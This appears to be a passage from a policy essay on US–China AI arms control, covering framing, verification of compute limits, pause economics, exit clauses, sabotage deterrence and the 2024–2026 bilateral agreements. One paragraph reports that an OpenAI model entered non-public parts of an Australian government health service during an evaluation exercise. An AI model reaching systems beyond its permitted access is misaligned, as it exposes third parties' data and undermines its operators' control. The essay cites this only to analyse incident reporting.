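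Both rulings can stand, as the government has argued, because they concern different actions under different laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). But the judges also differed in how readily they deferred to the Pentagon's judgement of the danger. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

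In this dispute, officials treated two limits on the use of AI as a security threat. A treaty limit might provoke a similar reaction, though Trump and Hegseth objected to a private company making the rules, and the government itself would negotiate and approve a treaty. Hegseth also asked only for lawful uses, and a treaty could change which uses are lawful.

### Whether the framing changes what governments do

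Officials may describe AI as a security matter simply because it can find targets and break codes, which gives it real strategic value. If so, they would refuse limits however they described it. Or the description itself may lead governments to do things they would not otherwise have done.

The Anthropic dispute is good evidence that framing can change what a government does at home. The two conditions were already in place when the Pentagon cleared the company for secret work, and it did not then consider them a security risk. By the following March, the President and the Defense Secretary had described the conditions as a threat to national security, although Claude had not become a tool for sabotage. This framing let them invoke powers that an ordinary contract dispute would not have given them.

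Security arguments may also change how much danger officials will tolerate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that such arguments change how institutions judge risk, and that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems. The Pentagon's AI strategy is consistent with this, since it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. But officials might have ranked the risks this way without any change in their tolerance for danger, simply because they had concluded that moving faster helps win wars.

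Evidence also suggests that strategic value matters more than the security label. Government agencies wanted Mythos badly enough to work with a company that the Pentagon had called hostile. Officials who speak of a race have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, and Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. If rhetoric determined policy, the agencies would have avoided Mythos and the government would have blocked the chip sales.

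The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. Hatz summarises research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb and warnings about a common danger led governments to seriously discuss proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including one to hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. But by one account Hatz cites, the Soviet Union still feared falling behind, despite the talk of humanity's survival, and rejected the American plan because it thought the plan would preserve American nuclear dominance. Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) gives another reason why states kept the bomb: they thought it was useful, even though relying on it invites catastrophe in the long run.

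A successful limit on something that rivals considered decisive would make it easier to judge whether framing or strategic value matters more. Biological weapons are not a clear example, because Dasdan rates their strategic value as limited, so either could explain their prohibition. The ozone treaty has the same problem, because officials described ozone as an environmental matter and the chemicals gave no state an edge over its rivals. The evidence suggests that framing can quickly change how a government treats its own companies, but has much less power to make a state accept a disadvantage against a rival.

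### Warnings of extinction in 2026

Many leading AI researchers signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings became much more prominent in 2026 and raised public support for limits. Local ballot measures against data centres may partly reflect that support, but it is hard to tell how much fear of extinction influenced them, since voters may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills.

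The warnings had persuaded part of the public but had less effect on the federal government. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times article of 13 September headlined "As fears of A.I. catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers". The warnings had not persuaded Trump, who would have to negotiate any limits with China.

A president could change course without putting humanity before the nation. Lewis-Jones (2025) points out in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national and existential security overlap, since a country cannot survive a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. Reagan's advisers did not ask him to sacrifice American interests for the ozone layer. Trump or a successor could likewise accept limits on AI to protect Americans, if convinced that an uncontrollable AI would kill them whichever country had built it.

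## When arms control works, and whether an AI agreement could be checked

A president who feared an uncontrollable AI would still need to know whether China was keeping its side of a bargain. The fifth step of the argument is that limits on advanced AI are a form of arms control, which rarely succeeds. But rivals have agreed to give up some weapons, and their reasons for giving up those and keeping others are a better guide to an AI agreement's chances than the overall success rate.

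### Which weapons states give up

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre think the success of arms control depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. To judge desirability, states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to the political order. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree clearly on what to restrict, keep to the rule and check on each other, and on how many of them have to join.

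Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to military value. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, whereas an army can manage without poison gas. They conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. AI's military value would therefore make it harder to limit.

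One arms control success is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which has held so far. The ban applies to lasers based on their purpose and doesn't limit their power, so armies could keep lasers for other uses. Permanent blinding seemed especially cruel, and no army relied on it.

Their account of the bombing of cities in the Second World War shows how a limit can fail even when both sides want it. At first, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets, and Hitler avoided bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Because the limit still allowed both air forces to bomb military targets, a navigation error was enough to break it.

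Some limits on military AI would have the same weakness. If two countries agreed to keep autonomous weapons away from cities, one malfunction might end the agreement. A limit on what each side builds in peacetime has better prospects. The American–Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and did not have to hold during combat. An agreement between the United States and China on training AI systems would share both advantages, but each country would need to be able to check what the other was building.

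### Why inspection can endanger the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating is not enough to explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its good faith by letting its rival inspect it. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch any cheating at once, and both sides would save the cost of arming. An explanation therefore has to account for why states refuse to let inspectors in.

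Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement has to reveal enough to reassure one side but not so much that the other becomes unsafe.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will keep its word if

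[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the watching state can offer as a reward and withdraw if it discovers cheating. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the weapons.

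Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon would bring a gain of 50, the state will comply as long as τ is at least 33 percent. If the gain would be 80, τ must be at least 67 percent, so the other side has to monitor more valuable weapons more closely.

When satellites and spies can detect that much, no inspectors are needed. Otherwise the state has to let inspectors in, and it can safely reveal only so much. Suppose inspections can safely catch up to half of all attempts, but any more would reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The two states could then agree to limit the first weapon, which requires 33 percent detection, but not the second, which requires more than half, even though both states would gain from limiting it. If inspections didn't carry this risk, the states could always agree on enough of them, however tempting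 the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three sets of negotiations. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

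Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of construction. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and conscripts could quickly fill new units. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections would have shown how little war material it had stockpiled, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to help against Germany.

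The superpowers faced the same trade-off when they negotiated the 1987 missile treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The two sides settled for much narrower access. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a neutron detector, also developed for the treaty, for telling apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside.

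The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so they are important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause that much of it. The evidence from Iraq is the most persuasive, because the government had almost nothing to hide and still refused to open up to inspectors.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Inspectors also need to be able to recognise a violation. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. They look at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and at how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and a close inspection reveals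 more about the inspected state when the technology is deeply embedded.

They applied these two scales to 24 military technologies. The table gives an example or two of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: close inspections, at a tolerable risk | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

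Nuclear technology is relatively well suited to arms control, despite its danger. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so inspectors need close access. But the plant is separate from conventional forces, so inspectors can see all of it and still learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Satellites moved into the dead zone as they became more useful. In the late 1970s the superpowers began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said the Shuttle was peaceful but could not find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could expose American secrets.

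The two studies differ on why the superpowers agreed to limit missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a similar freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles themselves had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because by the late 1960s military rockets stood in underground silos while rockets for space exploration still used large launch pads. The disagreement matters for AI because better satellites would not help check an agreement if military and civilian AI look the same from above.

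Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A system that plans air strikes may run on the same chips as one that plans deliveries, and the difference may lie deep in their software. A state could also convert one to the other far faster than it could turn a freighter into a battleship. AI is spreading through both armies and economies, so a rival that examined one system might learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about how states behave, such as what they may attack, instead of limits on what they own. But a violation of such a rule comes to light only after the damage is done.

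Coe and Vaynman's forecast goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI is partly a technology of that kind. They also discuss limits on military AI, which is harder to single out than AI in general. In a footnote, they mention that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell tanks from tractors by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody would have accepted that, but a cap on all very large AI training runs, civilian and military, would work in a similar way and require giving up much less. Inspectors would only need to know how much computing went into a system, not what it was for. But AI would still be deeply embedded, so inspections could still expose secrets.

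### Biological weapons, chemical weapons and the end of New START

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The agents are microscopic, and some have peaceful uses. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated the convention, and that the United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it. Yet none of the convention's 189 parties has used its right to withdraw.

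The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows inspections. The chemical industry is as widespread as biotechnology, but chemical weapons had only a narrow place in most armed forces, so inspectors looking for them learned little about anything else. The strongest resistance came from companies, which wanted to limit inspections to protect their trade secrets. Lamberth and Scharre count the convention among the most effective arms control agreements, though some states have violated it.

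Like chemistry, AI has many commercial uses, so AI companies would probably raise the same objection. But the American armed forces already use AI to choose targets and want to use it in almost everything they do. A visit to a data centre could therefore reveal much more about the armed forces than a visit to a chemical plant.

An agreement can be easy to check and still not last. Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to monitor, and the New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear forces for 15 years. But Russia accused the United States of not complying and suspended its participation before the treaty expired in February 2026.

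Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that adversaries are also more likely to reach agreements when a change of leader or unrest at home makes one of them harder to predict. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while states that had expected to be deceived may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive monitoring. The 1987 missile treaty seems to fit the second pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power two years earlier and Soviet leaders had begun to doubt their generals' objections to inspectors.

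If Vaynman is right, a new leader in Washington or Beijing could make possible an AI agreement that looks unlikely today. Many Americans expect China to cheat, so they would probably want intensive monitoring, and negotiators would have little time to invent it once an agreement became possible.

### What inspectors could learn from chips and data centres

Checking AI software directly is very difficult. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a smart weapon can look exactly like a dumb one, and that a state could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Devices that monitored the software continuously might help. But if a state improved its weapons' software just before a crisis, the devices would alert its rival, which could make the crisis worse.

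Chips are easier to check because they are physical objects, and training an advanced model takes many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let chips keep running existing AI services but not train much more powerful systems. Inspectors could limit how fast chips exchange data, since large training runs need thousands of chips working together. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would make sure they stayed off.

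Other proposals would have chips confirm their location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites work on that idea and on data-centre cooling. Cooling matters because a large data centre gives off so much heat that it is hard to hide.

The deeper the inspectors look, the more they can confirm and the more they might give away:

| Check | What it could show | What it might expose |
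|---|---|---|
| Count chips and measure power use | Whether a country's declared computing power is accurate | The size and location of its main data centres |
| Limit connections between chips | Whether a site could carry out a large training run | How the site is built |
| Examine records of training runs | How much computing went into each model | Training methods, customers and perhaps military work |
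| Test the models themselves | What the models can do | Weaknesses that a rival could exploit, or the models themselves if someone stole them |

Most governments could probably tolerate the first two checks, particularly where companies already announce their data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a secretive state, so China would find these checks harder to accept than the United States would. The other two checks come close to the inspections that the superpowers rejected.

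A trusted third party could check compliance and report only the result, but Iraq's experience gives governments reason to doubt that any third party would stay neutral. A technical solution would be better. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant could check one fact about a missile without revealing its design, and Lamberth and Scharre hope that software may one day do the same for AI. Fujimoto and Benz are doubtful about checks on how a model will behave, because researchers cannot yet read its inner workings reliably enough to convince every expert, a difficulty that does not affect counting chips.

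Counting chips has a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. On one standard test of image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, after three years the same chips could do what had once taken 16 times as many, so a cap on chips would have to fall over time to have the same effect. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors who missed the training might never find the model.

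### How long a pause could be worth checking

Even good inspections may become inadequate during a long pause. Gan, whose economic model supplied the earlier estimates of how fast a rival could catch up, asks when the cost of checking would exceed what the two countries gain from a pause. That cost rises during the pause because chips accumulate, which shortens the time a cheating country needs to catch up.

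In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 units if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if it goes undetected, but only 1.0 if its rival discovers the violation in time and the race restarts. At these values, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because cheating then yields an average of 2.5, the same as pausing.

The inspectors have to achieve that 32 percent before the cheat catches up with the leader. At the start of the pause this takes the follower 12 months. The inspections then have to be intense enough to produce findings at an average rate of 0.032 a month while cheating continues. As the time shrinks, that rate has to rise:

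m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

where m is the monthly rate and w is the number of months available. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause, and monitoring costs it 27 times m, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when w is 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
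| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation lasts until month 18.9 of the planned three-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation would end in month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. It would last until month 25.5 if both countries also did the same verified safety research.

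Rivals that are closer together have less time for an agreement. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up too quickly for any agreement to be possible at the main example's monitoring cost. If the two were also equal in capability, a country that broke the agreement would immediately take the lead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead brought no decisive advantage. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of progress at full speed, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If it is equivalent to only six months, cooperation never starts.

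The exact dates deserve little confidence because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations. The model is based on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With that scenario's much higher risks of catastrophe, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting the race would be so dangerous that the leader would not do it even after catching the follower cheating, so the threat of restarting would not deter the follower. The scenario's proposed five-year pause would outlast the agreement in all of these examples.

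The model also leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, because its monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Suppose that admitting inspectors also reduced each country's security by half a unit, whether or not it kept the agreement. The follower's catch-up time would then have to be at least 10.3 months, and the agreement would last less than six months instead of almost 19.

Deterring a violation is also easier than preventing one. The 32 percent chance of detection deters only a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undetected, which would worry most of its rivals.

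If chips keep accumulating, checks that were good enough in the first year may not be good enough in the third. This general point is more reliable than the numbers. Negotiators could respond by tightening inspections every year. They could also limit the number of chips each side installs, which would slow the accumulation.

### How an agreement would end

States will hesitate to join an agreement if they can't see how to leave it. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Finke asks what should end or relax a limit on the computing power used to train AI. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members have signed, that some other countries have a little capacity to develop advanced AI, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Finke also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and that governments fear AI roughly as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

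Finke first compares the exit clauses of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. None defines the conditions that would fulfil the treaty's purpose and end it. The clauses deal mainly with members that want to leave early. Several allow withdrawal if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, and the United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea withdrew from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003, but many other members do not accept that it has left.

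The paper then grades seven possible conditions on four qualities: how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can tell whether they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed time limit scores high for clarity and precedent but low for accuracy, because AI may be no safer when the time is up. Waiting for progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but no treaty offers a good precedent for it. The grades are one author's judgement, and nobody has tested them on negotiators.

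Finke recommends a combination in which the limit would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw earlier with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how fast a country outside the agreement might become a serious competitor. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, and members would need to learn of such a project and respond before it was finished. Four months is fairly short notice for a treaty, since 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer.

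The two papers are hard to reconcile. Finke's five years is much longer than most of Gan's agreements last. The proposals differ, though, because a cap on computing power would let AI keep improving through better methods. A notice period also helps only against a country that leaves openly. If a rival with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, a member might prefer to leave without giving notice and use that time as a head start.

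### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals could restrain one another without a treaty. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start with cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to missile strikes on a data centre.

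This approach is attractive because it requires no treaty or inspectors. Each government has less reason to start a project if it believes the others would wreck it. Washington and Beijing could adopt such a policy immediately, whereas an inspection system would take years to negotiate.

The economists and philosophers question whether the threat would last and whether anyone would believe it. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Gan cites, note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A state might bury its data centres, spread them out or use better AI to defend them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. Leaders who share that doubt will not take the threat seriously.

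Threatening sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in a way the name obscures. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it has been attacked, and it will know when that happens, but one that threatens sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about what is happening inside a data centre. It therefore faces the same detection problem as an inspector, with less access and more danger if it is wrong. The United States went to war with Iraq over weapons programmes that had ended years before. A similar mistake would be more dangerous against a rival that, unlike Iraq, could strike back with nuclear weapons.

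Threats of sabotage could also make inspections harder to arrange. A list of a country's main data centres would help inspectors count its chips, but a saboteur could also use it to choose targets. But an agreement needs some response to cheating, and in Coe and Vaynman's model that response may include limited attacks as well as sanctions or an arms race. A state might accept inspectors because it feared what a suspicious rival would do without them, as West Germany did in the 1960s. According to Vaynman and Volpe, German officials recognised that nuclear inspections would show Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb, and so give it less reason to attack.

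## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The American government says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. All of these are political promises that either government could drop without breaking a treaty. The two countries have not agreed to limit AI systems or to let inspectors into their data centres.

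Agreements about a dangerous technology differ in how much they restrict a state. Some only set up communication, so that governments can talk or warn each other. A rule on use limits what a state may do with weapons it already has. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep their stocks. A limit on capability restricts what a state may build or own, as the 1987 missile treaty did. A state that accepts a limit on capability gives up some strength in advance, whereas one that accepts a rule on use keeps its weapons and could quickly break the rule.

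### Talks and a nuclear statement in 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and explained how each country approached the risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

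When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes it the best-documented rule on AI that the two countries share. The rule covers only that decision, so both sides can still use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the person who decides how to respond. It also does not define human control or provide any way to check it.

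The statement required nothing new of the United States, which had made a broader commitment with Britain and France in 2022 that also covered the steps that inform a nuclear decision. But in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar promise, and six months later China did.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

Under Trump, the talks restarted in a different part of each government. Fudan University (2026) credits his visit to Beijing in May 2026 with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. Specialists based in the United States were more cautious, and DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

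In September, officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva talks, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side this time. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps keep AI under discussion, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks.

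Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue at the White House later in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each government then published, and the two texts are nearly identical:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
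| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy shows that the United States can say China accepted more than China itself says it did.

Both governments announced these results in lists of summit outcomes. *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists eight points. AI is seventh, between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Xinhua also reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum soon on preventing crises and communicating during them. That memorandum might matter more in an emergency over Taiwan than the AI channel, although Xinhua's description of it does not mention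 AI.

### What counts as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of the incidents the channel covers. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed before the summit that there be alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

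In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage, and a prompt warning could have explained what had happened. But Chinese officials would still have had to decide whether to believe it, because a spy agency caught in the act could give the same explanation. An honest warning would also have revealed something about what the model could do and how poorly its makers had controlled it.

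Chinese commentators have asked for more detail too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the channel cannot remain a verbal agreement. It calls for the two governments to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them fails to report.

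The same commentary calls for more countries to have a voice in AI governance, which Washington opposes. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place, though Trump and Xi had discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen.

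### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The US and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought at least minimum guardrails for AI would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

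Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC, as reported by AsiaOne, that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the second would let machines choose every target in an offensive as long as a general had ordered it.

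Even the first version requires only that a human be involved, and a person who spends a few seconds approving each target would meet that requirement. American commanders already say that humans make the final decision to shoot when they use Maven. The United States could therefore follow the second version of the rule, and perhaps the first, without changing how it fights. The second version is also much less restrictive than Anthropic's ban on using its models for lethal autonomous warfare, which the Pentagon treated as a security threat earlier in the year.

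China has not confirmed the understanding as Bessent described it. The official Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Xi had said much the same at the White House in September, so his words in Shenzhen are not evidence of a new commitment.

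Bessent may have been right despite the omission, since official accounts leave things out and a rule about military operations would fit within Xi's general principle. But the public evidence for the Shenzhen rule comes from one side, whereas both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the rule would work.

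### What the agreements leave out

| Date | What they agreed | Who announced it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing beyond holding the Geneva talks | Both, separately | Communication |
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | Rule on use |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | Both | Communication |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both | Communication |
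| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | Too vague to classify |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military actions | Bessent | Rule on use |

None of these agreements limits AI capability. Both countries may still train any model and build as many data centres as they can afford. The two rules on use do not provide for inspections, and inspectors would find compliance as hard to check as it is with other rules about military software.

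The United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The Chinese government probably disagrees. At the White House in September, Xi had said each country should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

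### How the incident channel compares with the 1963 hotline

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some commentators have likened the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline was actually a pair of teleprinters, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to install. Eight months earlier, during the Cuban missile crisis, official messages between the two capitals had taken hours to arrive. Their memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end.

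The hotline memorandum did not define an emergency, so the AI channel's lack of a threshold has a precedent. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, by mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to help the ship, not to join the war. The Soviets could see the aircraft and wanted to know what they were for, so both sides had a reason to communicate.

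One country may not be able to see an AI incident in the other, so a closer precedent is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They could agree on that threshold because everyone knows what a nuclear explosion is, whereas governments have no equally clear idea of when an AI system is out of control.

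In August 1963, less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, and the missile crisis had given the American and Soviet leaders a reason to finish them, so the treaty's timing is weak evidence that communication quickly leads to limits. The superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The hotline may have helped, but there is little reason to think it caused either agreement.

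### First steps or cheap statements

Supporters of the new arrangements think regular contact is valuable before there is anything to negotiate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit produced no major breakthroughs but created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. Yuyuan Tantian adds that governments cannot learn how AI risks develop unless someone collects reports of incidents.

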